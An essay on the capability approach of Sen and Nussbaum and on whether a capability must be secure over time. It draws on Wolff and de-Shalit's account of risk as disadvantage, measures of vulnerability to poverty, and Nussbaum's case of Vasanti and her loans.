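# Security of capabilities over time and dependence on AI

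## Capabilities, thresholds and the question of time

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people live, and how just their society is, by what they are able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in his 1979 Tanner Lecture, *Equality of What?*, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. In her theory, a society owes each of its members a minimum level, or threshold, of central capabilities, including health, education and a say in politics. Much of the later debate is about which capabilities belong on the list and how much of each is enough. Another question, about time, is whether a person has what justice requires if she is above the minimum today because of a medicine, an income or a friendship that somebody could withdraw tomorrow.

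### Functioning and capability

Sen objected to two ways of judging people's condition. Economists in the utilitarian tradition looked at how satisfied people were, while John Rawls and others looked at people's share of general-purpose resources such as income. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains his objection to both with the example of a bicycle. A bicycle gives most people a way to get around but is no use for this to a person without legs, so the number of bicycles people own is a poor measure of who can travel. A person without legs may love her bicycle and still have no transport, so her pleasure is a poor measure too. Sen added that very poor people often come to terms with their situation and report contentment, so measuring contentment misses their deprivation.

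Sen proposed looking at functionings and capabilities instead. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, having friends or cycling to work. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses to. Sen's standard illustration compares two hungry people. One has food in the kitchen but is fasting, perhaps for religious reasons, while the other is starving and has no food. Their nutritional functioning is the same, but their capabilities differ because the person who is fasting could eat and the starving person could not.

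A person who is fasting differs from one who is starving because she could eat. Anyone who assesses capability therefore has to consider what would follow if a person chose differently, not only her present state. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns records a later attempt by Sen to include this in the description of the functioning itself, so that fasting means choosing to starve when one has other options. That changes the vocabulary, but the assessor still needs to know whether the person could have eaten.

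Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, distinguishes three kinds of capability. Basic capabilities are the innate faculties that make later development possible, such as a newborn's capacity for language. Internal capabilities are developed traits and skills, such as being able to read, being fit enough to walk, or having the confidence to speak at a meeting. A combined capability is an internal capability together with the outside conditions needed to use it. Nussbaum's example is a state that educates its citizens to speak well on political matters and then represses political speech. Those citizens have the internal capability but not the combined one. Conversely, a country may leave people free to criticise the government but never teach many of them to argue or speak in public. Those people also lack the combined capability, though Nussbaum grants that their society has done at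 least some things right.

Nussbaum does not think the line between internal and combined capabilities is sharp, because people usually acquire a skill by using it and may lose it without opportunities to use it. Robeyns accepts the substance of the distinction but objects to the terminology. A capability is usually defined as a real opportunity, and a skill alone is not one, so she would rather call internal capabilities skills and character traits.

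### The threshold

Sen leaves each society to decide through public debate which capabilities matter. Nussbaum names ten: a life of normal length; bodily health, including food and shelter; bodily integrity, including free movement and safety from assault; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason, or the ability to form and examine one's own plan of life; affiliation, or living with others on terms of respect; a relation to other species and nature; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings, through participation, property and work.

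She argues that respect for human dignity requires a society to bring every citizen above an ample threshold in all ten capabilities. She means combined capabilities, so a government must secure the outside conditions people need as well as educate them. It does not have to make anyone function in a particular way. For example, someone who could eat well but chooses to fast is still above the threshold for nutrition.

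A surplus in one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another, and neither can money. If a government violates a citizen's constitutional right to religious freedom, she has a claim against it even if she is comfortable and well fed. Nussbaum accepts that this rule makes some situations tragic, meaning that every available choice wrongs somebody. For example, poor parents in the Indian state of Gujarat may keep a child out of school because the family needs the child's wages to survive. Nussbaum asks what would remove the need to trade schooling for food, whereas an economist would ask how much of one to trade for the other. She points to the state of Kerala, which introduced flexible school hours and a midday meal that more than offset the lost wages.

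Within limits, each nation sets the height of the threshold through its constitution, courts and legislature. Votes and religious freedom have to be equal, but housing may only need to be decent and ample. Nussbaum wants a level that is "aspirational but not utopian". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no country yet meets it, though she has suggested that Finland may be close. Stein, in *Nussbaum*, objects from a utilitarian standpoint that the theory would spend enormous sums on raising people toward the threshold even when they gain very little, and that Nussbaum offers no principle for resolving conflicts between people who are all below it. That objection bears on any proposal to make the threshold stricter, since more people would then fall below it and more claims would compete.

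### Two patients and one medicine

To set a threshold is to say how much of a capability a person must have. It is not yet to say for how long she must have it, or at whose discretion. A few entries on Nussbaum's list do refer to time or safety: the first concerns a whole life of normal length, and the third includes security against assault. Adequate food and shelter come with no such term. Her wording of the duty does not settle the matter either. A decent political order, she writes, must "secure to all citizens" a threshold level of the ten, and to secure a thing can mean to obtain it or to make it safe. (Her own later endorsement of what she calls capability security puts her on the side of making it safe.)

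The gap is widest for the outside conditions in a combined capability. A person who can read on Monday can normally still read on Tuesday, but the law, the price of a drug or another person's willingness to help can change by then.

Suppose two patients, Asha and Beth, have the same heart condition and take the same tablet each morning. Without it, neither could climb a flight of stairs. Asha gets hers under a law that entitles every resident to it. Several firms make it, and the health service must give a year's notice before changing the terms. Beth gets hers free from the only manufacturer in her country, under a goodwill scheme that the firm may end at any time, for any reason, and she could not afford the list price. Both women are well and can work and travel, and either could refuse the tablet. Today they have the same functioning and the same capability, unlike Sen's two hungry people,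 who had the same functioning but different capabilities.

Let *c*(*t*) be a person's level of some capability at time *t*, and let θ be the threshold. On the snapshot reading, a person meets the threshold if *c*(*t*) ≥ θ when she is assessed. On the security reading, she must also be able to count on *c*(*t*) ≥ θ at later times. Asha and Beth both meet the threshold on the snapshot reading. Only Asha meets it on the security reading, because Beth cannot count on staying above it, even if the firm has no plans to end the scheme.

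Most of the difficulty is in defining "count on". It could mean that the probability of *c*(*t*) staying at or above θ until some date *T* is at least *p*. Somebody would then have to choose *T* and *p*, and could not sensibly set *p* to 1, because parliaments repeal laws and factories burn down. It could also mean that nobody has the power to push a person below θ at will. The two interpretations can lead to different conclusions. Suppose Beth's manufacturer belongs to a devoted philanthropist, while a large faction in Asha's parliament is eager to cut the health budget. Beth's supply may then be more likely to last than Asha's, even though one person could end it at will.

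Security in either sense differs from what Robeyns calls robustness, the probability that a person who tries to exercise a capability will succeed. In her example, a man and a woman of equal talent both have the opportunity for professional success, but bias lowers the woman's chances. Robustness can be low at a single moment, so a defender of the snapshot reading can allow for it without looking ahead. Beth's capability is robust today because the tablet works if she takes it. But she lacks what the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call a secure functioning, one she has good prospects of sustaining.

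The snapshot reading has much in its favour. An assessor can examine Beth's present health, but to judge her prospects he needs a forecast, or at least a close look at the terms of the scheme. Repeated snapshots might also seem to capture everything that matters. If the firm ends the scheme, Beth falls below the threshold, and the next assessment will record the fall. If the firm never ends it, she will be in good health at every assessment for forty years, and it is hard to say when she suffered an injustice. A defender of the security reading has to say what Beth lacks during those forty years. Changing "health" on the list to "health one can rely on" does not meet this demand, because it assumes the security reading without arguing for it.

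A defender of the security reading also has to say how much security is enough. Nussbaum warns against setting a threshold so high that no nation could meet it under current conditions, and a demand for complete security would do that. So the plausible version of the reading treats security as a matter of degree. It needs a threshold for how secure a capability must be, in addition to the original threshold for how much of it a person must have.

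The same question arises for whole futures, because a description of a flourishing world can list what everybody has but omit who could take it away. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that harms no one. It argues that even this could fall far short of the best future humanity could feasibly reach, since good futures are a narrow target. A "mostly-great" future has at least half the value of that best future. In the essay's toy model, the value of a future is the product of independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected product is only about 0.03, although the average factor is a half. People may still be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence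 and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft, which are common although very few ways of shaping metal will fly, because engineers aimed at flight. Nussbaum's thresholds set a minimum, while the two essays compare futures with the best feasible one, so the claim about narrow targets does not transfer directly. But separate requirements compound in both cases. If a future had an independent 90 per cent chance of clearing each of the ten thresholds, it would clear all ten about 35 per cent of the time; if a security condition cut each chance to 80 per cent, it would do so about 11 per cent of the time. These percentages are invented, and assuming independence probably exaggerates the drop, since Nussbaum holds that the central capabilities support one another and a single good institution could make several of them safe at once.

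## Honey gatherers and casual workers: insecurity as a disadvantage

In *Disadvantage*, Wolff and de-Shalit (2007) give an account of what Beth would lack even if the firm kept up its goodwill scheme for forty years. They compare a casual employee, who may be out of work at any time, with a permanent employee on the same wages. The casual employee never loses her job, so the two women earn the same every month of their careers. Wolff and de-Shalit still count her as disadvantaged, because they hold that exceptional risk is itself a disadvantage, whether or not the feared event happens.

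They wrote the book for policy makers. In their view a government's most urgent task is to help the least advantaged, so it has to know who those people are, and it will miss some of them if it only looks at what people have at one moment.

### The freedom to sustain a functioning

Two of their cases come from Sen. In the Sundarbans, a forest on the southern edge of Bangladesh and West Bengal, very poor people live by collecting wild honey, which sells for a decent price in the city. Royal Bengal tigers, protected by a hunting ban, also live in the forest and kill fifty or more people there every year. The other case is from Sen's childhood in Dhaka. Kedra Mia, a Muslim day labourer, went to look for work in a Hindu neighbourhood during a period of communal violence. He knew the danger, but his family would otherwise have starved. Attackers knifed him in the street, and he died.

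Wolff and de-Shalit think Sen passed over the most striking thing about these people, which is that they accept a high risk of death to feed their families. Without the tigers and the knifemen, nothing would distinguish them from hundreds of millions of other poor people. A gatherer who comes home alive can buy food, so an assessor who looked only at what the family ate would see no difference between it and a shop worker's family.

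*Disadvantage* argues that capability theorists had concentrated on the freedom to achieve functionings and neglected the freedom to sustain them. Wolff and de-Shalit are also sceptical of the usual argument for looking at capabilities at all, because the literature offers few examples beyond the affluent person who fasts, and such people are rarely a concern for governments. Capabilities are also hard to observe and describe. If someone can afford a theatre ticket or a good meal, but not both, a full description of her position needs a separate chart for each combination of functionings she could reach. Wolff and de-Shalit therefore start from functionings, which an assessor can more or less see, and add the person's prospects of keeping them.

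The United Nations Development Programme's 1994 *Human Development Report* had already described human security as, in part, people's confidence that they will not lose today's opportunities tomorrow. *Disadvantage* adds an analysis of which risks matter and how they affect the people who bear them.

### Which risks count

Wolff and de-Shalit count only involuntary risks as disadvantages, because a life without risk would be neither possible nor attractive. It would be odd to call someone disadvantaged for the avoidable risks she takes on by starting a relationship or having a child. Their account also excludes risks people take for the thrill or in the hope of gain. A risk is involuntary, in the book's sense, when a person has no reasonable alternative to taking it, usually because avoiding it would bring a greater risk or a certain harm. The honey gatherers' risks therefore count, even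 though nobody physically forces them into the forest.

The risk must also be exceptional, meaning that it falls only, or more heavily, on part of the population. A war that threatens everybody leaves everybody worse off and may force a government to move money around, but it does not make anyone less advantaged than the rest. That limit suits a book about finding the least advantaged better than it suits a threshold theory, which holds that each person is owed a minimum. If the law protecting Asha's supply lapsed, her manufacturers closed, and every heart patient in the country came to depend on the goodwill scheme that supplies Beth, no patient would bear a risk that other patients escape. Yet Asha would be less secure than before, and Beth would be no more secure. A threshold theory has to account for Asha's loss, so it should use exceptional risk to compare people, not to decide whether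 any of them has enough.

One risk can be bigger than another because the harm is more likely, is more serious or would bring further risks. *Disadvantage* gives the example of a Bedouin village in the north-eastern Negev. Sewage and chemical waste from settlements and industries to the north ran into an open gorge beside the village and contaminated the wells. To keep their children away from the gorge, families had to send them to school along a busy road. They could not easily leave, because most of the surrounding land was a military zone, a nature reserve or the property of a kibbutz, and because they lived in tents and so had no houses to sell. Their risks were perhaps bigger than other people's in all three respects. Wolff and de-Shalit also make the chapter's most contestable claim, that the villagers were disadvantaged whether or not they knew what they were exposed to.

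### What insecurity does to people

The book distinguishes six effects of insecurity. For a tenant whose landlord may evict her at any time, the most obvious effect is that she may lose her shelter. Even if he never evicts her, she may suffer from anxiety, which can damage her health and spoil her leisure. The anxiety need not be in proportion to the danger. People often worry more about cancer from nuclear power stations than about radon seeping out of the granite under their own homes, which may be the larger risk. Fear may be the most important part of being insecure, since it can be there every day, while many feared events never occur.

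People also give things up to protect themselves. Someone afraid of being attacked spends money on taxis, or stays indoors and misses what she would have gone out for. Wolff and de-Shalit cite one account of the 1995 Chicago heat wave in which more people died in high-crime areas than in low-crime ones, apparently because residents were too frightened to open their windows at night or go out during the day. Other measures limit the harm from a misfortune without making it less likely. Insurance does this, and so does taking a second job because a relative's health is failing, which leaves less time for the family.

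The fifth effect is "planning blight". The term comes from town planning, where homeowners struggle to sell while a council considers a new road nearby, because few buyers will gamble on the outcome. Similarly, a person who is unsure of her job or her home may put off marrying or having children. In *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (Berges, 2006), Wolff gives the example of a man who would have to borrow for an expensive wedding and repay the loan over several years. It would be extremely imprudent for him to do so before he has secure work, so this kind of delay can be rational. The sixth effect, a paralysis of the will, is an extreme form of planning blight in which someone has lived with uncertainty for so long that she no longer plans even where planning would make sense.

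Insecurity tends to do the most harm to people who are already doing badly. For example, when a friend emigrates, it affects someone with three friends more than someone with thirty, and flu is more likely to kill people who are already ill.

Threats also differ in how they affect other functionings. An adjunct professor on short contracts risks losing her job, and if she buys her food with her salary, her nutrition is at risk too. Wolff and de-Shalit call this a cross-category risk. The honey gatherers face an inverse cross-category risk, because they endanger one functioning, life, to protect another.

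Surveys can easily miss inverse risks, since the functioning that people are protecting looks fine. The book reports an Israeli study of 2002–3 which found that one in five families could not guarantee their children proper nutrition. These families were not necessarily hungry. They filled up on cheap rice and pasta, so an assessor who asked only whether they had eaten would have found no problem. The poorer households consumed only 55 per cent of the calcium and 65 per cent of the protein consumed by people who could afford a proper diet. Diabetes was more than twice as common in families with carbohydrate-heavy diets, though this association does not by itself prove that the diet was the cause. To secure food, 24 per cent of families gave up other basics such as medical supplies or continuous electricity.

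### Genuine opportunities

Inverse risk also explains why chapter 4 of *Disadvantage* replaces the word "capability" with "genuine opportunity". A person must do something to use any opportunity, and what she must do can be trivial or ruinous. For example, every citizen might be able to acquire land in three different countries. In the first, she only has to register for a plot. In the second, she must clear and work the land through long, exhausting labour. In the third, she must save for years to buy it at a high market price. Saying only that citizens of all three have the capability to own land leaves out what they must do to get it, which is most of what matters.

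The book's main example is an unemployed single mother with no savings. She turns down a menial, badly paid full-time job far from home because she wants to see her children to school and look after them in the holidays. Wolff and de-Shalit think it too harsh to deny her support for herself on the ground that people must bear the consequences of their choices. But they also reject the idea that having below-average opportunities excuses everything. For example, a poor man who knows he may have left a candle burning beside a pile of newspapers, and cannot be bothered to check, is still responsible when several homes burn down. They also don't want officials to investigate whether each choice was truly free, which they regard as an endless task.

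They ask instead whether it is reasonable to expect the mother to take the job. The answer depends on how the job would affect her other functionings and their security, and on how well she is doing already. It also depends on what other people would lose if she refused, and on any special obligations or excuses. She has a genuine opportunity only if the burden and risk are reasonable for her to bear; otherwise the opportunity is merely formal.

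By this test, a man who can feed his children only by walking into tiger country has a formal opportunity to feed them but not a genuine one. The test also applies to a fallback, meaning what a person can turn to once a supply has ended. If Beth could replace the firm's tablets only by selling her house, she would have an alternative, but hardly one she could reasonably be expected to use. The full standard in *Disadvantage* is therefore that a government should guarantee people genuine opportunities for secure functionings. Someone who prefers Sen's terminology could accept most of this as an account of what makes an opportunity real and still use the word "capability".

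### Height and width

Wolff and de-Shalit refuse to combine the level of a functioning and its security into a single figure. One could calculate an "expected functioning" the way economists often calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. But the probabilities are rarely known with any precision, and even if they were, the single figure would leave out information. A person with a high but insecure income and a person with a lower but safer one may have the same expected income, and Wolff and de-Shalit want to leave open whether there is any fact about which person is better off.

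Losing this information is a serious problem when there is a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50, and one worker has a level of 100 with probability 0.6 and zero otherwise, while another has a level of 60 for certain. Both have an expected level of 60, but the first has a 0.4 probability of falling below the threshold.

- 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60
- 1 × 60 = 60

Both workers have an expected level of 60, well above the line. But the worker with the gamble has a 40 per cent chance of ending up with nothing, so only the worker with the certain 60 is secure. The gamble's average is above the line because the surplus in the good outcome offsets the shortfall in the bad one. Someone who accepts Nussbaum's rule against trading one capability for another has little reason to let a person's possible good outcome make up for her possible bad one.

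Security alone is not enough either. A person whose position is fixed at 30 for life has no uncertainty about it, but she is deprived every day.

So *Disadvantage* keeps two dimensions and draws them as a bar chart with one bar for each functioning. The height of the bar is the person's present level, and the width is her power to sustain that level if she tries. Someone who runs the average risk for her society gets a bar of average width. For employment, an employee of a medium-sized company might have a bar of about average width, a casual labourer a thin one, and a tenured full professor an extremely wide one. The chart is only schematic, since in most cases the widths would be rough estimates.

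A threshold theorist who borrows this picture has to alter it for two reasons. A society's average is no use as a standard if the whole society is precarious. A bar's width also represents a person's prospects of staying at her *present* level, while the security reading concerns whether she will stay above the minimum. A banker who may well lose half of an enormous income has a thin bar but runs almost no risk of poverty.

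Wolff and de-Shalit have doubts about thresholds. If getting someone over the line outranks everything else, a government should spend a large sum lifting one person over it, from 49 to 51, before spending the same money on people at 10. If progress below the line counts too, officials must again weigh one gain against another, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary. A required level of security has the same problem. Suppose the requirement is a 90 per cent chance of keeping one's home. A scheme that moves one tenant from 89 to 91 per cent meets it, and a scheme that moves another from 20 to 80 does not, though the second plainly does more good. It seems better to treat the requirement as a goal and to give credit for progress that falls short of it.

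### What a small yearly risk adds up to

A chance of loss is informative only if the period is stated. Let *q* be the chance that a person loses a supply in any one year, and suppose it is the same every year and independent of what happened before. The chance that she still has the supply after *n* years is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of loss | Still supplied after 10 years | Still supplied after 40 years |
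|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% |
| 1% | 90% | 67% |
| 5% | 60% | 13% |

A 1 per cent risk of losing a supply is almost negligible for one year, but if it recurs every year, about a third of the people who depend on the supply will lose it over a forty-year working life. For nine in ten to keep it that long, the yearly risk would have to be about a quarter of one per cent. Someone who relies on ten supplies, each with an independent 1 per cent yearly risk, has less than a 2 per cent chance of going forty years without losing any. If the supplies tend to fail together, she has a better chance of losing none, but she could lose several in a single year.

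Repeated snapshots may also fail to show how insecure a supply is. If the yearly risk of a break is 5 per cent, about six supplies in ten will run for a decade without one. A ten-year record without a break is therefore weak evidence that the next thirty years will go well.

The formula treats every loss as final, but many are temporary. A woman's supply might fail about once in ten years, for a month each time, while a man's fails about once a century, for ten years. If *U* is the average time between the end of one failure and the start of the next, and *D* is the average length of a failure, the share of time with the supply is *U* / (*U* + *D*). The woman has her supply about 99 per cent of the time and the man about 91 per cent, even though hers fails ten times as often.

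Even that comparison can mislead, because the harm a gap does depends on more than its length. A family with savings can bear a month without wages, but a month without heart tablets may kill a patient. People who lose their homes may also lose their jobs and their health, and getting the home back does not undo those losses. Insurance seldom makes a loss less likely, but it allows people to recover, or to recover sooner, which is why *Disadvantage* includes it in the analysis.

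### Measuring vulnerability to poverty

Development economists have tried to measure something close to security for one functioning, a household's level of consumption. The ordinary poverty rate counts the households below the poverty line at the time of the survey. *Assessing household vulnerability to poverty from cross-sectional data* (2002) defines *vulnerability* as the risk that a household now above the line will fall below it, or that a household now below it will stay there.

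Pritchett, Suryahadi and Sumarto (2000), in *Quantifying vulnerability to poverty*, proposed a measure and applied it to Indonesia. They define a household's vulnerability as the probability that it will have at least one episode of poverty in the near future. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *pₙ* are its chances of being poor in each of the next *n* years, and the years are independent, then its vulnerability is

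*V* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*).

The household counts as vulnerable if *V* is at least 0.5, meaning it is at least as likely as not to have a spell in poverty. *Quantifying Vulnerability to Poverty* uses this threshold to derive a second line above the poverty line, the level of spending below which a household is vulnerable. The proportion of households below this second line is a direct counterpart of the poverty rate.

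Pritchett and colleagues used two sets of panel data, which follow the same households over time. They set the poverty line so that 20 per cent of households were poor, and found that roughly 30 to 50 per cent were vulnerable. So for every two households that a survey at a single point in time would have counted as poor, one to three more were at substantial risk but would have been counted as doing well enough.

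This answers part of the complaint that nobody can assess security without knowing the future. With good data on the same households over several years, economists can estimate it about as well as they estimate many other things that governments act on. The measure does not settle how much security is enough. Even odds may be a sensible cut-off for deciding which villages should get a food programme, but a patient with a 45 per cent chance of losing her medicine would not say that she could count on it. How strict the cut-off is also depends on *n*. Over three years a household crosses it if its yearly chance of poverty is about 21 per cent, while over ten years 7 per cent is enough. Since a single episode of poverty is all that counts, a household that is poor for one year scores the same as one that never recovers.

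### If the risk never comes true

A remaining objection is that a risk which never materialises harms nobody, apart from the fear it causes and the money people spend on it. Most of the six effects do not answer this objection, because anxiety, precautions, insurance, postponed plans and paralysis of the will arise from the person's belief that she is at risk. Without that belief, only the possibility of loss remains. Wolff accepts that possibility as a disadvantage in itself. In the interview with Berges, he says that being at risk makes people worse off even if they do not know about it, and admits that the claim is controversial.

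*The Contribution of Security to Well-Being* (Herington 2019) tests whether insecurity is itself a disadvantage by comparing three women whose lives have been equally good up to the age of thirty. Ava then learns that she has a heart defect with a 30 per cent chance of killing her in any given year. Bao has the same defect, but because of a laboratory mix-up she is told that she is healthy. Carol is healthy and knows it. All three live outwardly identical lives until they die in a car accident at forty, although the chance of surviving ten years with the defect is only about 3 per cent. Ava's life was worse than Carol's because she was afraid. The remaining question is whether Bao, who was in the same danger as Ava but did not know it, also had a worse life than Carol.

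Many people feel that it was. Herington thinks they are mistaken, and he checks whether the main theories of well-being support them. If well-being is pleasant experience, Bao had as much of it as Carol. If it is getting what one wants, Bao may have wanted to be free of risk, and that wish was unfulfilled, though she never found out. But fulfilling such wishes seems to make little difference to how well a life goes. Herington imagines someone on the subway who wants an attractive stranger to find him attractive. The stranger does, but neither of them shows it, and he is no better off. Some philosophers count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. A fully informed Bao would know that the defect was never going to hurt her, and it is hard to see why she would mind it.

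The most serious defence Herington considers for the intuition is about planning. John (2011), in *Security, Knowledge and Well-being*, holds that fear cannot explain the value of physical security, and connects that value with what limited creatures need to act. As Herington reconstructs the argument, it is good for people to be able to make reasonable plans, and a plan is reasonable only if the beliefs it rests on are likely to be true. Nearly every plan assumes the planner will be alive to carry it out. Someone in grave danger therefore cannot plan reasonably, whether or not she knows of the danger.

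Herington replies with a fourth woman, Dina, who is perfectly healthy but believes, against good evidence, that she has Ava's defect. She makes only the shortest of plans and achieves little, and her actual safety does nothing for her. Bao, who believes she is well, plans just as Carol does. He goes on to ask why planning would be good for a person in itself. Perhaps it helps her understand her own actions, or allows her to achieve things and not merely receive them, or ties the parts of her life together over time. For any of these she needs to *believe* that she will be alive next year. She does not need it to be likely. He concludes that feeling secure and believing oneself secure can both make a life better, and that being secure in fact cannot, except through its results. (He had earlier taken the opposite view, that merely being at risk of losing basic goods is enough to lower well-being,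 which Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Security and Distribution, or Should You Care about Merely Possible Losses?*, disputes.)

This is a good argument about finished lives, but anyone who sets a threshold is judging lives still in progress. Herington acknowledges the difference. He grants that at thirty anyone would have strong reason to prefer Carol's position to Bao's, notes that *Disadvantage* is about judgements of that kind, and allows that there may be political obligations to protect people from grave risks. Of a thousand women in Bao's position at thirty, about 28 would reach forty, and a health service has to act before it can know which of them needed help.

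A government also could not aim just to make people believe they are secure. Suppose an employer convinces his casual staff that their jobs are permanent. They sleep better, stop postponing their weddings and take out mortgages. Those who keep their jobs may well be better off, but dismissal does the others serious harm, and more than if he had told them the truth.

The defender of the security reading must still explain what Beth lacked, and not only why governments should worry about people like her. The best reply comes from the idea of capability itself. A person who fasts all her life when she could have eaten has a capability that never shows in the record of what happened to her. If only what happened can count, we have to give up Sen's distinction between fasting and starving as well as the harm of unrealised risk. The two cases differ, because she could choose to eat, whereas Beth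 cannot choose whether to be at risk. But many of the things people want to be able to do take years, such as raising a child, training as a surgeon or paying off a house. Whether somebody has a real opportunity to do them *now* depends on whether the conditions will last. At thirty, Carol had a real opportunity to bring up a child to the age of ten. Bao had about a 3 per cent chance of living to do it. That she would have managed it does not turn that chance into an opportunity, just as winning a lottery does not show that the winner had always been in a position to become rich.

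If there is a serious chance that the firm will end its scheme, then Beth is in the same position on a smaller scale. She has her health each morning, but unlike Asha, she has no real opportunity to begin something that needs decades of good health. This is compatible with Herington's verdict on completed lives, which may well be right. However, the more reliable the firm really is, the less Beth lacks. If the chance of withdrawal were close to zero, she would have no complaint based on risk, and an objection to the firm's mere power over her would need another basis, such as the idea of domination.

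## Two loans and a welfare payment: what makes a supply secure

Beth could not count on her tablets because of the terms on which the firm supplied them. Nussbaum (2011), in *What Makes Life Good?*, describes a real case with the same structure. Vasanti was in her early thirties when Nussbaum met her in Ahmedabad, Gujarat, in about 1998. She had left a husband who drank, gambled and became increasingly abusive. Many women who leave their husbands end up on the street because their families refuse to have them back, but Vasanti's brothers took her in. She lived in their late father's shop, where they ran an auto parts business, and earned a small income using one of his old sewing machines to make eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops. Her brothers then lent her the money for another machine that rolls the edges of saris.

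She took the money but disliked depending on her brothers. Nussbaum adds in *Creating Capabilities* that they were married and had children, and their support could end at any time. Vasanti later discovered the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), which offers poor women credit, education and health care and runs a labour union. With SEWA's help she got a bank loan and paid her brothers back. When Nussbaum met her several years later, she had repaid almost all of the bank loan.

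### The terms of the two loans

An assessor who visited Vasanti a week before and a week after she changed lenders would have seen her doing the same work at the same machines. She depended on someone else's money both times. For Nussbaum, the difference is that her brothers could demand repayment at any time or turn her out of the house. With the SEWA loan, she could make the payments and even save some money as long as she worked regularly.

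Bankers would describe the brothers' loan as a demand loan, which the lender may call in at any time. The SEWA loan worked like a term loan, which the lender may call in only if the borrower breaks the agreement. Vasanti could still have lost the SEWA loan, because she might have missed her payments if she had injured her hand or if people had stopped buying saris. But keeping it depended mostly on what she did, whereas her brothers could demand repayment regardless. This difference fits Wolff and de-Shalit's measure of security, which is a person's power to sustain a functioning if she tries.

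The bank also had no stake in the rest of her life. The money was hers to use, Nussbaum writes, "even if she displeased her brothers". Through SEWA, Vasanti, who was a Brahmin, became close to Kokila, a woman from a lower caste, and the two worked against domestic violence in their community. If the brothers had disliked this friendship, they could, as her lenders, have made her choose between Kokila and the sewing machine. Nothing suggests that they would have done so, since Nussbaum describes her relationship with them as good, but her position was still insecure while she depended on them.

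Vasanti also relied on the same few people for her loan, her workplace and her home, so she could have lost all three in one family quarrel. With the bank loan, she no longer depended on the brothers for credit. If she went on living in the shop, they could still have turned her out, but she would have had savings and a machine to take with her.

Nussbaum calls access to credit a "fertile" capability, adapting Wolff and de-Shalit's term for a functioning that promotes others. The loan helped Vasanti stay away from her husband, take part in politics, make friends and respect herself. Nussbaum argues that governments should look for fertile capabilities because money spent on them achieves more. But when the supply of a fertile capability fails, the capabilities it supports suffer too. If Vasanti had lost her loan, she would have lost income, and with it some of her power to refuse to return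 to a violent marriage. Security therefore matters most for capabilities that support many others.

The SEWA loan was secure only for a woman who already had one. Nussbaum calls it good luck that one of India's best non-governmental organisations was near Vasanti, because Gujarat's government offered no credit, legal aid or health care that might have helped her. SEWA had helped more than 50,000 members by then, but it did not owe a loan to every poor woman in the state. Under Nussbaum's theory, the duty fell to Gujarat, which had not met it even after Vasanti found a lender she could rely on.

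### Capability security

Nussbaum takes the idea of a secure functioning from Wolff and de-Shalit's *Disadvantage* and renames it capability security. She agrees with them that a government must give people a capability in a way that "they can count on it for the future". She adds that Wolff and de-Shalit, working with new immigrant groups in Britain and Israel, found that security about the future was overwhelmingly important to these people's ability to use and enjoy every capability on her list.

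The new name makes a small difference. A secure functioning is something a person already does or is, but an opportunity she has never used can also be secure or insecure. For example, a woman in steady work may never have claimed unemployment benefit. If parliament abolishes it, nothing she does or is changes that day, but she can no longer afford to walk out on a bad employer. A fallback like this is an opportunity, so Nussbaum's term covers it more naturally.

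*On Fertile Functionings* (de-Shalit and Wolff, 2013), a reply to Nussbaum's book, restates the idea in two parts. People want to sustain their level of functioning over time and to be free from the worry that comes with ongoing risk. Nussbaum separates the two, treating the feeling of security as one aspect of emotional health and capability security as an objective matter. A government that "bewitches people into believing they are secure" when they are not has not provided capability security. Conversely, a pensioner whose income is safe but who lies awake over every rumour of cuts has a problem with her emotional health, which accurate information might cure.

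Nussbaum says we should also ask how far a society has protected each capability from "the whims of the market or from power politics". A written constitution often helps, if politicians can amend it only by a laborious process that needs more than a simple majority. But it makes people more secure only if they can go to court to enforce it and have good reason to trust the judges.

India provides examples of both success and failure. In 2002 it amended its constitution to make schooling an enforceable fundamental right, and its Supreme Court ordered all government schools to adopt Kerala's midday meal. India also bans parents from trying to learn the sex of a fetus, to prevent sex-selective abortion, but Nussbaum reports that officials rarely enforce the ban. Security against domestic violence is on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, but the police gave Vasanti no help against her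 husband.

Protecting people from both the market and politics is difficult. Governments usually protect people from the market by supplying something themselves or regulating those who do, but the next election can then disrupt the supply. Private property and contracts offer some protection from politicians but leave people exposed to price changes and bankruptcies. Someone with both a state pension and her own savings is safer than someone with twice as much of either, because the two are less likely to fail at the same time.

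A constitutional rule that stops a bare majority from cutting a benefit may also stop it from replacing the benefit with a better one. Nussbaum leaves much of the setting of thresholds to ordinary democratic politics, so she could hardly want a constitution to fix every payment. The constitution could guarantee adequate food, for example, and let the legislature decide how to provide it. Courts would then need the power to judge whether the legislature had provided enough. Nussbaum asks how much power courts should have and says that capability theorists have so far explored such issues too little.

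### Losing a capability from outside or from inside

A combined capability depends on both skills and circumstances. A person can lose it when her circumstances change, as Vasanti would have if her brothers had called in their loan. She can also lose it because skills may fade without use. A supply that spares someone the need to use a skill may therefore cause that skill to fade, and the person will notice only when the supply ends.

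If the brothers had paid Vasanti a monthly allowance equal to her earnings, she could have eaten just as well without sewing. But after ten years she would have been slower at the machine, and her customers would have gone elsewhere. If the allowance had stopped then, she would have been worse off than if it had stopped in the first month. The loan had the opposite effect, because she could benefit from it only by working. Nussbaum counts Vasanti's sewing skill, political skill and new self-confidence among her internal capabilities, and Vasanti would have kept all of these for some time if SEWA's bank had failed.

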